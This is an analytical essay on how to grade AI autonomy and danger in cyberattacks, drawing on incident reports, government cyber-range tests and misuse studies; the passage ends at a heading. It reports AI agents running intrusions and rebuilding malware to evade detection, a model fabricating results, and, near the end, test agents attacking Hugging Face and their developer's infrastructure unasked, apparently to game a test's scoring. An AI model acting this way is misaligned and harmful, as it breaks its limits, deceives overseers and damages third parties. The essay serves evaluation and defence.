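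As with XBOW's prompts and tools, the work of building the harness is probably best left out of the count, since the operation doesn't depend on the builders once it is running. If it is left out, the assessor should name the harness as part of the operating conditions, because the share belongs to the model and harness together. Repairs made during an attack, however, can count as human direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI workflows registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mostly to revise the instruction files that drove the workflows. Those revisions count as direction if the phishing would otherwise have stalled.

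The count also needs a defined end point for the operation. Anthropic found signs that the espionage group passed its access to other teams for longer-term work, and the estimate excludes whatever those teams did.

### Critics without the logs

Outside experts doubted the figure soon after Anthropic published it. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*) that the campaign looked like a hybrid in which AI coordinated the work under human direction. She found 90 per cent hard to accept because it is still difficult to link complex phases without human validation. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought much of the account was plausible but probably overstated. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude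 was hijacked to automate cyberattacks* reports that some researchers suspected the claims were marketing.

Anthropic does benefit when people think its model is powerful, but a report that spies used it against governments and companies is also bad publicity. None of these critics had the logs or offered a count of their own. Mitrokotsa's point about validation is a fair reason to lower the figure, but Anthropic had already reported that the model fabricated results, so the disagreement is about how much work the validation took.

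Her other objection, that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies, is harder to answer. In remarks to fellow professionals quoted by CyberScoop, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made the related point that nobody outside knows which tasks AI sped up, which ordinary tools could have done, or how often people had to intervene. People, AI models and conventional software all carry out parts of an attack, so a task that no person did wasn't necessarily done by a model. A network scanner, for example, can send thousands of requests without making any choices. High request rates therefore show that nobody was typing each command, but not that Claude was deciding what to do.

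Anthropic's one piece of evidence on this is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out. The company interprets this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a human reader. That supports the claim that a model did the analysis, but it doesn't support any particular percentage.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders recognise an attack. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Publishing them would have helped confirm the intrusions but not the autonomy share, because an internet address or a file signature doesn't show who made a decision. To check the share, an outsider would need timestamped transcripts showing each point where the software waited for a person and what the person then changed.

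Even complete transcripts from Anthropic might not cover a whole operation, because the company sees only what happens on Claude. Irregular points out that attackers can spread one campaign over several AI providers so that each sees only a fragment. If another model had done the early research, a total based on Anthropic's records would not include that work.

Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, took the orchestration more seriously than the percentage, telling Live Science that the individual attacks were trivial but that AI largely drove their coordination. Calculating the share by counting commands would give coordination almost no weight, since choosing the next target might take one line.

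Anthropic's 2026 report relies less on a single number. It says that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in a theft of login tokens covering more than 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, but it gives no percentage. It focuses on *uplift*, meaning how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Uplift differs from the share of work done without human direction, because a hacker who directs every step may still work many times faster with AI.

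### Scope and direction

The autonomy share also depends on *scope*, the part of an attack that the system's task covers. Direction is the human help the system needs within that task. If the task covers a fraction *g* of the attack's units, and the system performs a fraction *d* of those units without human direction, then its share of the whole attack is *g* × *d*.

Suppose an agent finds and exploits a flaw in the retailer's web server without human direction, and this takes 100 of the theft's 1,000 commands. Its scope is 0.1 and it handles all of that scope by itself, so its share of the theft is 10 per cent. Another agent takes part in every phase, but people choose nine out of ten of its commands. Its scope is 1 and it handles a tenth of that scope by itself, so its share is also 10 per cent. The difference matters to a security team because the first agent could attack a thousand web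 servers overnight with nobody watching, while the second would need a person at the keyboard for each victim.

Real cases occupy different corners of the same grid.

| | Needs frequent direction | Needs little or no direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow scope** | A chatbot that drafts an exploit while a person tests and corrects each version | exploit_agent, and GTG-20006's malware rebuilding |
| **Wide scope** | The Mexican government breach | A HACCA, by definition |

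GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. If so, they changed and rebuilt it until nothing detected it, then staged the new version for use. The agents did this with little help, but it was one task within a much larger espionage operation. During the intrusions, the group's AI ran commands and moved through victims' networks under the operator's direction. One attacker can therefore appear in two cells of the table, depending on the task. The 2025 espionage campaign had a wide scope and falls somewhere between the two columns.

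A scale with a single sequence of levels can rank the top left corner of the grid lowest and the bottom right highest, but the other two corners have no natural order. Shahriar and colleagues grade by approval, so they would rank exploit_agent, whose steps nobody approved, above the Mexican breach. A scale that counted attack phases would rank the Mexican breach higher. exploit_agent fits awkwardly on both Recorded Future's scale and Google's for the same reason.

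ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, can show how widely an AI took part in an attack, but not how much of the attack it carried out without human direction. When Anthropic mapped the activity of banned accounts to ATT&CK, the catalogue had no identifiers for AI-directed execution without human intervention.

An assessor who reports *g* and *d* separately keeps scope and independence distinct, provided both use the same unit. The exploit agent would score 0.1 for scope and 1 for independence, because writing an exploit unaided is full autonomy over a small part of an attack, not a low level of autonomy. Since the agent already works without human direction, it could come closer to a HACCA only by learning the other phases of an attack.

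## Placing a model on a scale by testing it

Safeguards have to be ready before a model goes on sale, so a developer can't wait for investigators to reconstruct an attack. It can instead put the model on a cyber range, give it a goal and let it work without further instructions or human approval of its steps. To turn the result into a level, the tester must decide how far a model has to get, how often it has to succeed, and against what kind of network.

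### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before release, built a cyber range called The Last Ones that simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The builders planted a chain of weaknesses, so there is always a route to the goal. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test the first break-in.

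AISI gives each run up to 100 million tokens, or word fragments. The limit covers both what the model reads and what it writes, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The model learns whether it has completed the task but gets no hints about partial progress. A run's score is how many of the 32 steps the model completes.

The test network has no security team or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. On the retailer's network, one noisy scan might have ended the theft. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore limits its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" where someone has already gained access for the model. In a graded scale, these are the operating conditions.

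| Model | Results published | Average steps, of 32 | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

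The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 is a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, which planned to let anyone download it.

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks by themselves. Two months later Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in only three in ten attempts, which is hardly reliable, so the February conclusion still held in a strict sense. The July figures make that conclusion look much weaker, at least for undefended networks.

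### Average steps and completed runs

A model's level could depend on the average number of steps it completes, which shows how far it usually gets, or on the share of runs it completes, which shows how often it reaches the goal.

Suppose a scale's second-highest level required a model to complete more than half of the steps on average. Kimi K3 would reach it, but Opus 4.6, at exactly half, would not. If the level required finishing more than half of the runs, Kimi K3 and the first version of Mythos Preview would both fall well short. Both would qualify if it required only one completed run, but that result would also depend on the number of attempts. A model that finishes one run in ten on average has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and an 88 per cent chance in twenty.

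The average can also be misleading about individual runs. Mythos Preview's ten runs in April totaled about 220 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6. The gap between the two models' averages comes mostly from the three complete runs.

The share of completed runs can rise very quickly as the success rate per step improves. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that a failed step ends the run, and that success at one step doesn't affect the next. If the chance of success at each step is *p*, the chance of finishing is *p*³². The success rate per step can then be estimated as the 32nd root of the share of completed runs.

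| Runs completed | Implied success per step |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93.1% |
| 3 in 10 | 96.3% |
| 6 in 10 | 98.4% |
| 7 in 10 | 98.9% |
| 9 in 10 | 99.7% |

On these assumptions, the newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the older one's completions by gaining about two percentage points at each step. Small gains in skill would then produce large gains in completed runs. A model could go from rarely finishing to usually finishing with little warning, which matters for a trigger based on completed runs. AISI reported on the two versions about a month apart, under the same name.

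The assumptions are doubtful, though, and AISI's own averages can be used to check them. The same formula can be used to calculate how many steps a model should complete on average for any given *p*. The average number of steps therefore implies a share of completed runs, which can be compared with the actual share.

| Model | Average steps | Completions implied | Completions observed |
|---|---|---|---|
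| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Every model finished less often than expected from its average. With only ten runs each, any one of these gaps could be chance, but they are all in the same direction. Most likely, some later steps are much harder than the rest, so runs get a long way and then stop.

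In that case, a higher completion rate can require a large improvement in one skill. In the extreme case, a model always succeeds at 31 steps and succeeds at the remaining one 30 per cent of the time. It also finishes three runs in ten, but to reach six in ten it has to double its success rate at the hard step. Models do seem to get stuck in particular places. On Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, the first version of Mythos Preview never got past the ordinary office computing sections. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

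Steps can also affect each other. A model that maps the network badly at the start will do worse at many later steps, and any tokens it wastes early on leave fewer for the rest of the run. A failed step doesn't have to end the run, since a model whose exploit doesn't work can try again until its tokens run out. The range's builders also chose to divide the attack into 32 steps. If they had divided the same attack into 16 larger steps, three completions in ten would imply 92.8 per cent success per step. A success rate per step on one range therefore can't be applied to another.

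Chance could also explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. If both had the same true ability and nine completions between them, the newer version would still lead by three or more almost one time in five. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI also measures hacking ability on a continuous scale. Its cyber time horizons work like METR's for software, but use a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50. The tasks are self-contained exercises, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. Human experts were timed on over a third of them, and AISI relies on experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest.

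AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes when each attempt may use 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't yet know whether that was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

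A continuous measure appeals to people writing rules because nobody has to argue about where one level ends and the next begins. A rule could impose one duty at a horizon of one hour and a heavier duty at eight. The immediate problem is that the measure is running out of tasks that models can't solve. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit.

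AISI keeps the limit low partly because models otherwise succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. The low limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it understates what they can do.

The two AISI measures can give very different impressions of the same period. Going from 16 minutes to 20 hours, the human time for The Last Ones, takes a little over six doublings. At 4.7 months each, a trend starting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025 would reach 20 hours in early 2028. Mythos Preview completed the 20-hour range in April 2026. The gap exists partly because Mythos Preview beat the trend and partly because the tests have different criteria. The horizon requires 80 per cent success with 2.5 million tokens, while Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts with up to 40 times as many.

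A horizon also doesn't measure whether a model can link one phase of an operation to the next, because each exercise stands alone. It is closer to a measure of component skills than of end-to-end operations. The same is true of AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these into four grades of difficulty, from tasks for a technical non-expert to tasks for an expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at such tasks.

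### Scores for skills and operations together

In March 2025, Google DeepMind tried to cover whole attacks with short tests. Its researchers studied more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, picked out seven typical sequences of phases, and wrote 50 challenges spread across the phases. They were looking for bottlenecks, the phases where attackers spend the most time or money and where AI would therefore help most. This was a sensible approach when no model could finish a whole attack. But as the arithmetic for The Last Ones shows, success at separate phases is weak evidence that a model can get through all of them in a row.

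The Cyber Weapon Index, which the consultancy Booz Allen (2026) launched in September, scores two abilities separately and then averages the scores. The first is finding vulnerabilities in compiled software without access to the source code. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier*, the easier of the two tests for this ability uses planted flaws in a small section of code, and the harder one requires finding unknown flaws in a large section. The second ability is carrying out an intrusion on a test network, scored by how far the model gets from reconnaissance to administrative control. The testers run the intrusion both with and without giving the model a valid login.

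Booz Allen checks results against network traffic, machine logs and intrusion sensors, so a model's false claims of success don't count. This is a strength because Claude often invented results in the 2025 spying campaign. In the October edition, which covers 30 models, Claude Opus 5 ranked first and took full administrative control in every attempt. The highest score for attack execution was still 86, so the score must measure more than whether the model reached the goal.

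The index's average of the two scores is harder to defend. A model that scores 90 for finding flaws and 10 for running attacks gets 50, and so does one that scores 50 for both. An experienced intruder would find the first more useful, while someone with no skills would prefer the second. Averaging hides the distinction between having a skill and carrying out a whole operation, which developers and lawmakers disagree about. Reading the two scores separately would be a better way to assign a level.

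### A range without a planted route

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing commercially sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way through. Two OpenAI models solved it, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

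Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network, which has separate account systems for the company's offices, administrators and researchers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. The models started without a login on a machine connected to the network. AISI gave them only a goal, which was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested these hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools.

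GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth run short. With the success rates equal, only time and money separate the two models:

| Median run | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
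| Cost | $429 | $168 |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives "just over five hours" for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably the time of its fastest run. Both numbers may be right, but anyone using speed to place a model on a scale would need to state which one they used.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the models, since a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering them could all have helped. It doesn't apply to real networks, where the attack could easily go worse than it did on the range. On the range, nobody responded to the security software's alerts. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual today.

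A misconfigured router in the test set-up also let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

The Last Ones leaves out the first break-in, and in Zero Energy the error removed much of it. The models that solved these ranges needed no human direction for the phases included, but the results don't show that a model can carry out every phase of an attack alone. Placing a model at a top level that covers the whole operation would need a separate test of the break-in.

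A single range is also a coarse measure. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and the two newer models always did, so the range separates models into two groups but can't rank them within either. The range took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. A scale defined by particular tests would need new ones at about the same rate, and after each replacement it would be unclear whether Level 4 still meant the same thing.

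Counting the steps a model completes is also harder on ranges without a planted route. A tester can do it when the builders have laid out 32 steps, but when a model may find its own way through, there is no agreed list of steps, and completed runs are the natural measure.

Skill tests have also distinguished the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. The skill and the operation improved together, so a scale based on either would have shown the change.

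### One model at several levels

A test result depends on the harness, token budget and target as well as the model. The results with the Incalmo toolkit show how much the harness matters. Booz Allen gives its models no tool menu or additional software, and AISI uses a simple harness, so both would probably place the same model lower than a tester using Incalmo would on networks that suit Incalmo.

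The token budget has a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues found that on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, the scores of all ten models they examined were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had stopped improving, Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newer Mythos Preview because it was already completing most of the steps.

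A model may score low at a small budget only because it ran out of tokens. Newer models make more use of large budgets, so a fixed small budget increasingly understates their ability. Two generations with similar scores at 2.5 million tokens may have very different scores at 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report performance across a range of budgets. They add that results at large budgets show what a rich attacker could achieve, while results at small budgets show what almost anyone could.

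How the tester divides a token budget also matters, since one long run may get further than several short ones, or the reverse. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget into separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a software project. They didn't include cyber tasks in that comparison, but a network is also a lasting environment, and a model that starts again loses the machines it has already taken over.

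Scores also depend on whether models are told that their answers are right, which is less visible in a report and easy to forget. In the main part of the study, which was outside cybersecurity, models answered hard exam questions and could resubmit. Extra attempts raised their scores by about 25 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was right and by about 9 points when they weren't. In AISI's cyber tests, models are told when they have succeeded. A real intruder gets some of this feedback from the network, such as when a password works, but gets no confirmation from it that the attack is complete.

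Safeguards can move a model from the top of a scale to the bottom. When Booz Allen tested Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 without special access from their providers, both refused to carry out attacks. AISI tested the OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model and disagree, because one measured what the model can do and the other measured what the public can get it to do. A developer needs the first result to decide whether to add safeguards, and the second to check whether they work.

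Because of these effects, success is stronger evidence than failure. If a model completes a range, it has at least that ability under those conditions. If it fails, it might have succeeded with a better harness, more tokens or fewer refusals. To claim that a model falls below a level, a developer should show that its performance stops improving as the budget grows and that a serious attempt at a better harness doesn't change the result. This is much more work than showing that a model has reached the level.

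### Conditions to report with a level

Two laboratories can assign the same level to a model only if each publishes enough for the other to repeat its test. The joint test of Kimi K3 and the December test of GPT-6.2 Astra show what that involves.

| Condition | Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Left on, but didn't prevent the attack | Cyber safeguards off |
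| Starting point | Inside the network | Network access without a login, and more access than intended |
| Route | Planted, 32 steps | None planted |
| Defences | None | Automatic protection, nobody responding |
| Tokens per run | Limit of 100 million | Median use of 73.1 million |
| Goal | Control of the whole network | The research administrator's scrambled password |
| Result | 1 of 10 runs, 17 steps on average | 12 of 12 runs |

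A full report would also give the exact version of the model, since the two versions of Mythos Preview got different results under one name. It would describe the harness in enough detail to rebuild it, and state how many runs the tester excluded and why, and whether anyone intervened. On both ranges the models worked alone, so the results show how far a model gets without help but not how much help it would need to finish. A model stuck at step 18 might need one hint or a dozen. Testers could let an expert intervene whenever a run stalls and count the interventions, which would bring the test much closer to measuring what a scale of human direction is meant to grade. AISI's tests of Zero Energy didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

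Even under identical conditions, two tests of the same model can give different results. If two laboratories each run a model ten times on a range that it truly completes half the time, their results will differ by three completions or more about a quarter of the time. Three completions is also the gap that separated the two versions of Mythos Preview. With 40 runs each, a gap of at least 30 percentage points would occur about one time in a hundred. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 40 runs would cost about $6,700.

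## How far an autonomy level tracks danger

An autonomy level helps with decisions about safeguards only if systems at higher levels are more dangerous than systems at lower ones. The largest body of evidence that they are comes from Anthropic's records of people who misused its models. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched the attack techniques in it to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations.

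They then scored each attacker from 0 to 100 with the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which adds up how threatening the person is, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. Security teams traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero on any of them makes the whole risk zero. Adding them lets a case score above zero even if one factor is zero. For example, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally end up with a working exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplying would give this case no risk, because the beginner has no harmful intent. ARiES ranks how much a case should worry defenders, but because it adds the factors, it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

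### The campaign that scored 100

The spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 got the maximum risk score. Its operators used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, and technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. Each therefore accounts for about 7 or 8 per cent of the variation.

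Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to orchestration. The attackers connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools, and the AI ran the commands, chose what to do next, and linked reconnaissance, break-in, lateral movement and theft into one operation. If Guru and colleagues are right, an autonomy level would have identified the most dangerous attacker in the set, which a count of techniques did not.

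This explanation rests on one campaign. Because ARiES is a sum, a score of 100 means full marks on every part, including attacker threat and damage. A state-sponsored group that broke into government systems would probably have scored high on both with much less automation. Nobody measured the autonomy share of the other 831 accounts, so the study can't show that risk rises with autonomy in general.

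The nearest thing to such a measurement suggests that autonomy and risk are not strongly linked. About 80 per cent of the attackers misused Claude Code, which can run commands as well as suggest them. But attackers who used only the chat interface, only the programming interface or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. The choice of tool is a rough measure of autonomy, because a Claude Code user can still approve every command. Even so, a strong link between autonomy and risk should have produced some difference between these groups.

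Using AI for lateral movement did predict risk. Most attackers wanted help with preparation, and 69 per cent used Claude to develop capabilities, mainly malware. Only 54 attackers used it to move through a victim's network, and they averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole set. This supports a scale based on phases, since these attackers had brought AI into the live part of an intrusion whether or not they directed each step. The scoring method may partly explain the result, because ARiES gives lateral movement some of its highest weights.

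Anthropic built the score and chose the accounts, keeping those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. An agent that works on an attack for days leaves far more detail than a single request for an exploit, so the sample may over-represent the kind of misuse rated most dangerous in the study. The sample also excludes attackers who avoided detection or used only another company's model. The share of attackers at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may account for some of the rise.

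### Worms and single exploits

Software could attack computers without human direction long before language models existed. Conficker, a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in late 2008, infected millions of machines by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. No person selected its targets or approved each copy. If spreading counts as the operation, Conficker's autonomy share was 100 per cent, though it contained no AI.

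Independence from people is easy to achieve when the task is narrow and the conditions are predictable. Unlike a worm, an AI agent can adapt by looking for another flaw once owners patch the first, but an autonomy share doesn't measure that ability.

*Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations* (Wettstein, 2025), an MIT thesis, grades autonomy separately from lethality. It examines Conficker and Stuxnet, the worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, and concludes that cyber operations currently have low to medium autonomy and low lethality. Both worms spread by themselves, but how autonomous they are depends on the definition. Conficker ranks near the top of a scale based on how few decisions humans make during the attack, but near the bottom of one based on how well the software adapts to the unexpected.

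Grading autonomy and danger separately gives a clearer picture than using a single grade. In past cases such as loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, Wettstein found that weapons were harder to bring into military use the more autonomous and the more lethal they were. Wettstein's thesis also runs one simulated cyber system through three interfaces. A person takes part in each decision in the first and supervises in the second, while the system acts alone in the third. Changing the interface changes the autonomy but not the underlying system, as with VulnBot's modes.

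However, lethality is the wrong second grade for most hacking. The theft from the retailer kills nobody, and Stuxnet counts as barely lethal even though it wrecked industrial equipment. A civilian version would need a severity grade that includes financial losses, stolen data and interrupted services.

An attack can be severe even if an AI's only autonomous contribution is a single exploit. Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021, was in a logging component that a vast number of programs used. If an AI had found it first and handed an exploit to an experienced team, the team could have entered thousands of organisations before anyone had a patch.

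Booz Allen makes a similar argument from its tests of 18 models. Only one could carry out a full attack, but the consultancy says this ability is "not the threshold for danger". Seventeen got into the test network by themselves, and four gained full control of it. A safeguard that applied only at the top level would have missed sixteen models that could break in.

### What a novice's direction is worth

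If an AI needs a person, the danger depends partly on who that person has to be. RAND has tested this in two steps. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the first, a randomised trial that AISI commissioned and that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted three chains of hacking challenges, and half of the participants had access to AI models.

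AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical backgrounds, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the models helped them more with starting an attack than with carrying it through. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40 per cent of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

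Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code.

| | People with AI chatbots | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | Solved all of them |
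| Human part | Did the hacking, with advice from the model | Gave plain prompts and dealt with stalled programs |

Claude Code's use of the models cost less than $20 for all the challenges together. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge.

The comparison shows a large change, but it can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of Claude Code, which let the models run commands instead of explaining them to a person. RAND's researchers, not novices, typed the prompts, although they kept expertise out of them. In one case, a model also found and used progress that a different model had left behind.

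None of the targets had active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. AISI's harder range also lacked active defenders, which limits its results. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating those results as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

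Restarting a stalled program counts as human direction because the attack would otherwise stop, but nearly anyone could do it. A scale that gives a restart the same weight as an expert's choice of attack route will rate the system too low, and a safeguard tied to that rating will start too late.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers at OALABS recovered from a server an attacker had broken into. The attacker typed vague instructions such as "recon this", and Claude Code researched the targets' exposed services, wrote and ran exploits, and collected data. The attacks breached at least 14 companies. The attacker was constantly involved, so a count of prompts would suggest close human direction, but the agent supplied most of the skill.

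The attacker's inexperience mattered in other ways. The logs contain no evidence that he made money from the stolen data. He copied his agents onto a machine that someone else controlled, and the owner gave the complete record to the researchers. He also asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name. An expert would have concealed the operation and planned how to profit from the theft, but a test that ends when the model reaches its goal doesn't measure either.

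Evidence from hacking competitions also suggests that expert direction still helps on harder problems. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experienced users wrote more technically detailed prompts and got better results, while novices' weak prompts led to errors and failed tasks. Some novices repeated the same request, hoping for a better answer. Others used the AI to learn unfamiliar concepts and then solved challenges they couldn't otherwise have approached.

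Hack The Box, which runs a platform for hacking practice, concludes from its own competition that AI adds most when people who already understand the problem direct it. The figures in ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) don't clearly support that conclusion. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of other teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 per cent. The speed advantage of teams with AI did grow among the strongest teams, and the best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Teams chose whether to use AI, so neither ratio shows how much it helped, as Hack The Box acknowledges. Hack The Box also sells training, so it benefits from the conclusion that expertise still matters.

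An assessor could deal with this by recording the skill each intervention required as well as the number of interventions. When a test run stalls, a novice and an expert could each try to restart it from the same point. If they succeed equally often, directing the AI takes too little skill to hold an attacker back. RAND's results suggest that this is already true of many attacks on undefended targets.

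### Attacks that nobody ordered

During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the agents also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and that they ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test cyber risks.

Accounts differ about the purpose of the attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, says the agents were trying to get the test's solutions so they could cheat. METR, which investigated independently in August, concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. In both accounts, people gave the agents the goal of doing well on the test, and the agents came up with the attack as a way to achieve it.

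A system may be able to continue an attack without human direction even if a human asked for it, and a system that starts an attack no human asked for may still need human direction to continue.

| | Somebody ordered the attack | Nobody ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs people to continue** | The Mexican government breach | An agent asks its user for a password "to finish a backup" and uses it to enter another company's network (invented) |
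| **Needs little or no direction** | exploit_agent | The Hugging Face break-in |

A scale whose top level is "no human involvement" gives exploit_agent's work and the Hugging Face break-in the same rating, though they call for different safeguards. A developer can limit the danger from exploit_agent's owner by refusing hostile requests, checking customers' identities and closing accounts. Those measures do little against incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where no customer made a hostile request. Preventing those depends on isolating agents, monitoring them and training them not to take forbidden shortcuts.

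Target selection doesn't separate the two properties either. The owner of exploit_agent may not have known which websites it would attack next, but wanted it to attack some. The agents at OpenAI chose a target even though nobody wanted them to attack anyone.

An agent's autonomy still limits how far it can take an attack that nobody ordered. An agent that needs an expert's help at every step is unlikely to complete an intrusion without that expert's knowledge. But the autonomy level doesn't show how likely an agent is to start such an attack. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the same test joined the attack on Hugging Face, though some of the others may never have had the opportunity. Testers could measure the tendency directly by giving agents a hard task with a forbidden shortcut and counting how many take it.

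An attack can also start on someone's orders and then go beyond them. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* discusses a new American programme under which private companies may hack foreign criminal groups with government approval. If operators lost control of AI agents during such an operation, the agents could hit the wrong systems, interfere with other American operations or provoke another state. The article recommends that operators be able to intervene or shut an agent down, that agents keep tamper-proof logs, and that companies report operations that exceed their approved scope. An investigator would need those logs and the original instructions to tell which parts of an attack someone had ordered.

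### Four scores for a jailbreak

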